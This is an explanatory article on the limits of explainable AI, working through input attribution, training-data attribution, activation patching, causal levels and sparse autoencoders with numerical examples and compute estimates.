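# Scalability, causal reasoning and neuroscientific grounding: three limits of explainable AI

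## What explanation methods return, and what is asked of them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for finding out why a trained model produced a given output. These methods are needed because of how models are built. Engineers choose a network's layout and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on its examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules or can simply read them off the numbers. This is a problem when a decision calls for a reason, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, points to healthcare, finance and law as examples. Many of the older methods treat the model as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs. A newer branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations.

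A good language model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but the answer alone does not show how the model produced it. The model may have memorised a similar string, or it may first identify the state as Texas and then identify the capital of Texas. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models contain both crude and sophisticated mechanisms, so the useful question is which of them handles a particular task.

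### From a prompt to the next word

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes how relevant each token so far is to the current one and brings over a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. This is how information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

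Both parts add their results to the running vector and leave its earlier content in place. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts this in one line:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is what the attention heads contribute and f is what the MLP contributes. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions from identifiable parts, which explanation methods can try to separate. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u). This computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a longer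 answer, the model appends the chosen token and runs another forward pass.

A network's parameters are the weights fixed by training, which are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers or vectors that its parts produce while processing one input, so they differ between a prompt about Dallas and one about Oakland.

A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the score for "Austin", would change if some other number changed by a tiny amount while everything else stayed fixed. A backward pass through the network computes this rate for all the numbers at once. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters to reduce prediction errors. Explanation methods compute gradients in the same way, but with respect to inputs or activations. Because a gradient is a local slope, the gradient at "Dallas" may not predict the effect of deleting "Dallas".

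### What each family of methods gives back

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to an output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group attributions by whether they score elements of the input, training examples or internal components. They find that all three kinds rely on the same few techniques, which are changing something and observing the output, computing a gradient, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour.

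Input attribution takes the model and the prompt and returns a score for each token. For the Dallas prompt, the scores might be high for "Dallas" and "capital" and near zero for "The". The most direct method is to blank out one word at a time and record how far the probability of "Austin" falls. A method called LIME runs the model on many variants of the prompt with words missing, fits a linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as scores. Blanking out single words misses cases where two words matter only together. The Shapley value accounts for these cases by averaging a word's added contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added. All of these methods require deciding what "removing" a word means, and Palikhe and colleagues note that the right choice is unclear. Whatever the choice, the result is a set of weights on the words in the prompt, so it includes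 nothing about Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

Training-data attribution traces the same output back to the documents the model learned from. In its cleanest form, leave-one-out, a researcher retrains the model without one document and compares the two probabilities of "Austin". For the Dallas prompt, the method would return a ranked list of documents, perhaps with an encyclopaedia article on Texas at the top. Near-copies of the prompt at the top would support the memorisation explanation.

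A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a variable off a model's activations. To build a probe for states, a researcher collects sentences about cities in many states, records the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to name the state, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. Given the Dallas prompt, the probe might return "Texas" from the activations at the last token in some middle layer. The researcher has to choose the variable in advance, so a probe can't reveal a variable that nobody suspected.

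Feature dictionaries drop that requirement. Single neurons are a poor vocabulary, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis for why, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, where a feature is a direction in the activations that is taken to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions d and rewrites each activation vector a as a short sum:

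a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset and nearly all the coefficients c are zero. For the Dallas prompt the output would be a list of active features with their strengths, which a reader or another model then labels "Texas" or "state capitals" after looking at other texts that activate them. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a well-known case from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. One feature there became active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model announced that it was the bridge.

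A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. Circuit methods return a diagram. For the Dallas prompt, it might have an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", arrows from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", and perhaps a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The method in *Circuit Tracing* produces such diagrams by replacing the MLPs with a more readable component trained to imitate them, then computing how the readable parts feed one another on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured such a circuit for almost exactly this prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, compare a diagram of one prompt to the trace of a single program run, which does not directly show how the model stores facts about places in general.

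The last family of methods returns sentences. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers or justify its answer afterwards, or a second model can describe what the first model's features respond to. For the Dallas prompt, the explanation might read, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Explanations of this kind are the easiest to understand, but they are also the hardest to trust because a model that had memorised the whole string could write the same sentence.

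Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model carried out. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. It illustrates the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account that has little to do with how the model reached it. Anyone running a network can inspect every activation, but nobody has a correct description of the computation in terms of concepts such as cities and states to compare an explanation with. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness only indirectly, for instance by deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still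 calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

### Changing the inside of a model

Several of these families need experiments to check their answers, usually ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablating an activation disturbs all the information it carries, which in the Dallas run may include that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a city and that it calls for a capital. Activation patching instead copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A researcher runs the model on the Dallas prompt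 and saves the activations, then runs it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Sacramento" towards "Austin". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so only parts that deal with the difference between the cities should show an effect.

Researchers often put the result on a common scale, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, by dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

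patch score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Let m be the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 6 on the Dallas ("clean") prompt, −4 on the Oakland ("corrupted") prompt, and 1 on the Oakland prompt after one activation is copied in from the Dallas run. The patch score is then (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5/10, so this activation restores half the difference. Copying from Dallas into Oakland tests whether the activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, but copying from Oakland into Dallas tests whether the behaviour depended on it, so the two can give different results.

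The literature uses the terms "patching" and "ablation" inconsistently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, while Heimersheim and Nanda say that zero and mean ablation can count as types of patching. "Causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" are all names for patching or for variants of it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

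How much such experiments establish depends on the question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into a hierarchy of levels and illustrates them with everyday examples. The right-hand column below adapts these examples to the Dallas prompt.

| Level | Everyday question | Question about the model |
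|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Across many prompts, does this activation go together with the answer "Austin"? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | If somebody overwrites this activation, how does the probability of "Austin" change? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The model answered "Austin" on this run. Would it have done so with a different activation here? |

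Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold, while intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x from outside. Pearl mentions that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Suppose that half of a shop's customers are careful about their teeth. Of the careful customers, 80% buy toothpaste and 40% buy floss; of the rest, 20% buy toothpaste and 10% buy floss. Within each group, the two purchases are independent. Four in five toothpaste buyers are then careful, so the probability of floss given toothpaste is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Among people who don't buy toothpaste, it is 16%. If the shop instead puts toothpaste into every basket, half the customers are still careful, so the probability of floss is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. It would also be 25% if the shop removed all the toothpaste. The general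 formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is the common cause (here, being careful), and it holds if x and y have no other common cause.

Data on who bought what, however plentiful, cannot yield the 25% without an assumption about what causes what. Pearl argues that answers at one level do not carry upwards to the next. A counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), is harder still because it concerns a case in which x′ and y′ have already happened. A researcher can answer questions at all the levels with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable is produced by its causes.

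In *Position*, which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place the methods on this ladder. A probe that reads "Texas" off a layer, a feature dictionary, and a label that correctly predicts when a feature will be active all supply associations. Ablation and patching supply interventions, which support claims about average effects over the prompts tested. They argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a network differs from a patient with a headache, because anyone who has the parameters can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and answer the counterfactual question, at least for that prompt. That answer does not by itself extend to other prompts, and a claim that the activation is necessary must also state what was to stay fixed.

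### Three demands

*XAI2Brain* (2026), a perspective article on relating AI models to brains, lists scalability, causal reasoning and neuroscientific grounding as limits of current explanation methods. Each term covers more than one demand.

Scalability depends on compute, completeness and the human effort needed to read the result. Compute includes the forward and backward passes an explanation takes and any training of another large network it first requires. Completeness is the share of the model's computation that the explanation accounts for and the share of prompts on which the method works at all. These requirements conflict. Scores for the words of the Dallas prompt take seconds to read but leave out everything between the prompt and the answer. A full graph of features contains far more, so Lindsey and colleagues, in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, prune theirs and group related features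 by hand, which makes the graph readable but discards part of it. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the grouping step time-intensive and proposes that a language model do it. This could reduce the human hours needed without making the explanation more complete.

A causal explanation should specify whether the cause is in the model or in the world, as well as the level of the claim. A network trained on the shop's receipts will learn to predict floss with 34% probability when the toothpaste entry says yes and 16% when it says no. Changing the entry changes the prediction, so the entry is a cause of the output inside the model, even though buying toothpaste doesn't cause people to buy floss. An explanation method with access only to the network can establish only the claim about the model, but a manager who wants to sell more floss needs to know what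 causes people to buy it. Similarly, in the Dallas prompt, an activation for "Texas" may cause the model to output "Austin", but patching experiments can't show what made Austin the capital, because those causes lie in the history of Texas.

Neuroscientific grounding can mean at least three things. The first is borrowing the experimental standards of neuroscience, such as the controls a researcher needs before concluding from a lesion that the damaged region performs a function. An ablation is a kind of lesion, so the same standard applies whether or not the network resembles a brain. The second is borrowing theories, such as the idea that a brain represents a scene with a few active cells out of very many, to decide what to look for in a network. The third is matching models to recordings. Researchers would scan people's brains as they read sentences like the Dallas prompt, then fit an encoding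 model, a regression that predicts the recorded brain activity from the network's activations. They would compare its score with the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Even a score at the ceiling would be an association in Pearl's sense, and would not show whether the network or the reader uses Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer, Austin.

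## The cost of attributing an output to inputs or training data

Scoring how much each word of a prompt contributed to an output does not require inspecting the network's internals, but it does require running the model many times. To credit a word such as "Dallas" fairly, a researcher needs the model's output with and without it while various other words are also missing, and each extra word in the prompt doubles the number of such combinations.

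### The Shapley value

Let N be the n words of a prompt. Let f(S) be the model's output, say its score for one answer, when it receives only the words in S and a placeholder in every other position. The Shapley value of word i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is what word i adds to the words in S, so the sum is the average of what word i adds across all orderings.

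*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's score for positive sentiment is 3 on the full sentence, 1 when both "never" and "fails" are masked, and −1 when only one of them is. Unmasking "never" first changes the score by −1 − 1 = −2, and unmasking it after "fails" changes the score by 3 − (−1) = 4. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1, and "fails" also gets 1 by the same calculation. The two values add up to 2, the difference between the score for the full sentence and the score with both words masked.

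The Shapley value is the only way of assigning scores that has that last property and three others: interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. These properties determine how credit is divided, but not whether the credit is causal. The scores can also lose a lot of information. If the model's score with only one of the two words visible were 100 instead of −1, each word would still get (99 − 97)/2 = 1, so nobody could tell from the scores that the sentence contains a double negative.

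For 20 words, the formula needs the model's output on 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, which is feasible with a small model. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. No computer will ever run that many passes, so an exact answer would need a shortcut based on the structure of f. Such shortcuts exist for some models. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods among those with exact algorithms.

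Efficient computation of exact Shapley values is unlikely to be possible for most neural networks. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2021) proves that the computation is #P-hard even for logistic regression, when absent inputs take random, independent values. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and every known algorithm for that takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns the regression's weighted sum into a probability, since exact Shapley values for the sum itself are easy to compute. In 2025, Reda Marzouk and co-authors proved similar results for a wide range of neural networks, including when fixed values replace absent inputs, which is closer to masking words. These theorems concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations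 for the functions that trained models compute.

### Sampling the masks

KernelSHAP, the best-known approximation, turns the average into a regression. A researcher draws a sample of masks, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function of which words were visible by minimising

Σ_S w(S) × [ f(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i ]², where w(S) = 1 / [ |S| (n − |S|) C(n, |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The fit must match the model exactly on the full prompt and on the fully masked one. If the sum ran over all the other subsets, the coefficients φ_i would be exactly the Shapley values, but with a sample they are estimates that improve as the sample grows. The weights are largest for masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing. In a 1,000-token prompt, the one-token subsets together have about 250 times the total weight of the 500-token subsets.

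LIME's linear fit gives more weight to masks close to the original prompt and penalises coefficients so that most of them are zero. The resulting explanation is shorter but has weaker guarantees. Palikhe and colleagues point out that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output, and that a word can get a lower score for one model than for another even if it matters more to the first.

The computation either method needs is easy to estimate. A forward pass takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. For 100 billion active parameters and 1,000 tokens, that is 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. With 10,000 masks, the total is 2 × 10¹⁸. A current accelerator chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. That is practical for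 one disputed medical or legal decision but impractical for every answer a chatbot gives, because each explanation takes as much computation as reading the prompt 10,000 times.

*llmSHAP* (2025), an analysis of Shapley methods for language models, notes that attribution takes even more computation when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers in every run. A researcher could reduce the computation by keeping the original reasoning fixed while masking the prompt, but the reasoning may repeat the word that the mask hides. If the model instead writes 20,000 new tokens of reasoning for each mask, the computation grows 21-fold, to about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Choosing tokens at random also adds noise. According to *llmSHAP*, repeated sampling for each mask steadies the scores but requires more runs, and it does not restore the property that the scores add up to the output. Storing one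 output per mask and reusing it restores that property.

It is harder to say whether 10,000 masks are enough. Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at about 100 runs per input, which meant 11,126 runs on a crime dataset with 101 input variables. Adding the variables one at a time in random orders gave a mean squared error of 2.7, and a refined version of KernelSHAP gave 0.75. Their own method, OddSHAP, gave 0.13, about a twentieth of the first error for the same number of runs. On texts of 14 words, another method did slightly better than OddSHAP. At the same rate, a 1,000-token prompt would need 100,000 masks, ten times the number assumed above, and there would be no exact values to check the result against.

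OddSHAP's gain comes from a fact already visible in the "never fails" example. Split f into an odd part, [f(S) − f(N∖S)]/2, and an even part, [f(S) + f(N∖S)]/2. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, so an estimator can save computation by ignoring the even part. This also explains why it helps to run every mask together with its complement, which researchers had done for years without a full explanation. But the even part contains the double negative, which Shapley values leave out however they are estimated.

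### Gradients

Anyone who has the model's parameters can use gradients instead of masks. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens and takes about as much compute as two forward passes, however many tokens there are to score. The usual method multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and sums the products to get the token's score.

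The trouble with a local slope shows in a function that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though removing x altogether would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline x′, such as an all-zero vector, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

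In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the right total. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do for their own baseline. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over perhaps 50 points.

The table gives the bill for the same 1,000-token prompt and 100-billion-parameter model.

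| Method | Runs | Operations | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 10³⁰¹ forward passes | 2 × 10³¹⁵ | How words act together |
| KernelSHAP or LIME | 10,000 forward passes | 2 × 10¹⁸ | The same, plus sampling error |
| Integrated gradients | 50 forward and backward passes | 3 × 10¹⁶ | The effect of removing words in other combinations |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward and backward pass | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Everything beyond a tiny change |

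Integrated gradients requires about 67 times less computation than the sampled masks. But its path runs through vectors partway between an empty baseline and a word, which correspond to no text the model has processed, and changing the baseline can change the scores. It also requires gradients, which customers cannot get if they can reach a model only through a company's interface. Masking requires only the outputs and their probabilities.

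### Buying back the interactions

An interaction is an effect that a set of words has together and that their separate effects don't account for. Scoring all interactions of up to five words among 100 would mean considering on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, sets. SPEX avoids the list by betting that only a few matter. It rests on an exact rewriting of f as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of words T:

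f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} F(T)

In the invented example, "never" and "fails" have coefficients of −0.5 each and the pair has 1.5, so here the double negative stands out. SPEX finds such large coefficients without computing all of them. It uses masks that put the coefficients into a few hundred groups, so that the outputs reveal only each group's total. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one. Shifting the masks in a planned way flips the sign of a group's total in a pattern that depends on which set of words the large coefficient belongs to. SPEX identifies the set from this pattern using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. It then subtracts what it has found and repeats the process. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, from 31,488 for prompts of 93 to 215 elements to 43,008 for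 those of 974 to 1,992.

Kang and colleagues tested the result by hiding random words and measuring how well each explanation predicted the model's output. They report R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The table covers their longest inputs for each task. The sentiment model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the question-answering model was Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion parameters.

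| Task | Elements | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on a paragraph (DROP) | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

KernelSHAP does very badly on this test, but its scores are meant to divide up one output, not to predict others. The test also hides about half the words at random, so R² measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on badly damaged text, which is narrower than faithfulness to the computation behind the original answer. Even on this test, SPEX leaves 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained.

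A case study gives better evidence that interactions are worth computing. The researchers altered the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people, and added a last sentence saying that pulling the lever could strain an unstretched body. The right answer is not to pull the lever, but Llama-3.2-3B gave it only 11.8% of the time. KernelSHAP gave positive scores to many words around "pulling" and "lever". SPEX assigned negative effects to many words of the last sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8% when the researchers deleted that sentence, even though it supports the right answer.

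Tens of thousands of runs is still a lot, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a pattern in the interactions. When a set of words has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. Among the strongest sets, over 80% of the subsets obtained by dropping one word were also strong. Boosted decision trees, which build up a prediction by splitting on one variable after another, are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks, trains the trees to predict its outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, it matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs, using around 200 coefficients. Its smallest budget for a 512-word text was 9,216 runs, close to the 10,000 in the calculation above. The question-answering models had 8 billion parameters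 according to the paper's main text and 3 billion according to its appendix. Either size is far smaller than the model in that calculation.

Both methods depend on their assumptions. SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX did poorly on artificial functions whose five-element interactions came without smaller ones. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes interactions, cites an earlier algorithm, the sparse Möbius transform, whose complexity grows only as nK log n if K interactions matter. But Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because it amplifies small errors in the outputs.

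Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, raise a further objection, which is that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, whether or not the trees resemble the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, extracts interactions from trees much faster and then estimates a correction from the gap between the trees and the model:

φ(f) = φ(f̂) + φ(f − f̂)

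where f̂ is the function the trees compute. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, and it can handle thousands of inputs. The correction is the part that scales badly. For interactions of up to k elements, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, and Thies and colleagues advise using it mainly below 30 inputs unless the number of runs is far above n^(k−1). For triples in a 1,000-token prompt, that means far more than a million runs. A user with 10,000 runs has to trust the trees.

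### Tracing an output to training data

The same methods can attribute an output to training documents instead of words if f(S) is the output of a model trained only on the documents in S. Each subset then requires a full training run. Butler and colleagues could apply ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images, because other researchers had already trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of it. Nobody can train a large language model that many times.

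Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Let L(z, θ) be the model's error on document z with parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the θ with the lowest average error. Giving document z slightly more weight would move that lowest point a little. The resulting change in an output f, such as the log-probability of "Austin", per unit of added weight is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

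The gradient ∇L describes how the error on the document changes with the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which describes how sharply that error curves in each direction. H⁻¹ uses this curvature to convert ∇L into a change in the parameters, and ∇f converts that change into a change in the output. Removing one of M documents changes its weight by −1/M, so the formula can estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model.

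The obstacle is the matrix H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting H directly would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations.

One way around this is to avoid writing H down. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017, solved for H⁻¹∇f by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, which takes only a few backward passes each time. For the largest models this is still slow. EK-FAC instead treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, that part of H would have 10¹⁶ entries, while the two smaller matrices together have 2 × 10⁸. In 2023, Roger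 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute influences in language models of up to 52 billion parameters, considering only the MLP layers.

After that, each candidate document needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much work as one pass of training over it. For this reason, Grosse and co-authors searched only part of the data. In 2025, Tyler Chang and co-authors published a method that searched the whole corpus, but for a smaller model. They compressed each gradient to a short vector that they could store and search, and covered more than 160 billion tokens for a model of 8 billion parameters. Their method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding the passages that affected the model's prediction but worse at finding passages that stated the fact in question, and someone asking where a model "got" a fact could mean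 either.

The formula also makes assumptions that large networks violate, chiefly that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Juhan Bae and co-authors showed in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks often poorly match the results of retraining from scratch. The estimates better match the effect of adjusting the trained network to the new weighting of the data while keeping it close to its current parameters and predictions. A high influence score is therefore weak evidence that the model would have lacked the fact had it been trained without the document.

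### A thousand scores and one reader

Even if attribution required no computation, the user would still receive 1,000 numbers for a 1,000-token prompt, most of them for words like "the". Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, that people struggle to use scores for many low-level inputs, such as single pixels, though they offer no measurements. Interactions make this worse, since 1,000 tokens form 499,500 pairs. The sparse methods cut the list to a few hundred terms at most, but a term may involve four scattered words. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than single scores, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating interpretability, finds that complex interactions between words are still hard for researchers to interpret. Neither the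 SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper tested whether seeing the interactions helped people predict the model's behavior.

Grouping tokens into larger units reduces the number of model runs needed. Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods that score paragraphs first, then sentences and words where it seems worthwhile. For a prompt of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, exact Shapley values for the paragraphs need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. Scoring the sentences in the top paragraph while leaving the other paragraphs visible needs 2⁵ = 32 more. The user gets 15 scores with no sampling error, using about a tenth as many runs as the 10,000 masks require. Larger units can also make interactions readable. On one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

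The choice of groups affects the attributions, however. A paragraph whose sentences push the output in opposite directions can score near zero, and then nobody examines its sentences individually. Group boundaries also change how credit is divided. If a model answers correctly only when it sees three particular sentences together, each sentence gets a third of the credit when scored separately. If two are in one paragraph and the third is in another, scoring by paragraph gives each paragraph half, so the third sentence's share rises from a third to a half.

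## The cost of breaking a large model into readable parts

The choice of units also matters inside the model. The neuron is the obvious unit, because the network consists of neurons and anyone with the parameters can record when each one fires. To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that most activate the neuron and look for what they have in common.

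A single neuron often responds to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way of splitting neurons into simpler subunits, gives examples from a small version of Google's Gemma 3 language model. One neuron responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. In 2023, an OpenAI project interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

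Superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, but three concepts are enough. In an example with invented numbers, a network represents "dog" by the activations (1, 0), "heart" by (0, 1) and "apple" by (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron fires for dogs and apples and the second for hearts and apples, so both look polysemantic even though every concept has its own direction. But a dog at strength 0.6 together with a heart at strength 0.8 produces exactly the activations of an apple. A network can tolerate such confusions if the concepts rarely occur together. The confusions also shrink as the number of neurons grows. With 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, which leaves room for far more than 4,096 nearly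 separate concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the right explanation, a researcher has to recover the directions from the activations without knowing the concepts in advance. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the standard method. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

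f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and offsets b are learned. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of features with a strength above zero, multiplied by a penalty λ that the researcher chooses. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K strongest features.

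This example uses the dictionary of "dog", "heart" and "apple", with offsets of zero and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. The two neurons have activations x = (3.2, 4.1). The encoder multiplies x by each direction, giving 3.2 for "dog", 4.1 for "heart" and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.2 for "apple". With a threshold of 4.5, only "apple" is active. The decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), so the squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Other thresholds could make "dog" and "heart" active instead. They would reconstruct x perfectly, but two active features would make the loss 0.2, so training favours "apple".

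With λ = 0.005, the loss would be 0.015 for "apple" and 0.01 for "dog" and "heart" together, so the same activations would count as a dog and a heart. The loss rewards short and accurate descriptions of the activations. It has no term for whether people can understand a feature or whether later layers use it.

### From one layer to whole models

The first dictionaries for commercial models appeared in 2024, and each covered a single layer. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features for GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens.

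Later releases have covered many more layers with smaller dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its first Gemma Scope suite used about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have from 16,000 to about a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this suite required about 110 petabytes of storage and has more than a trillion trained parameters.

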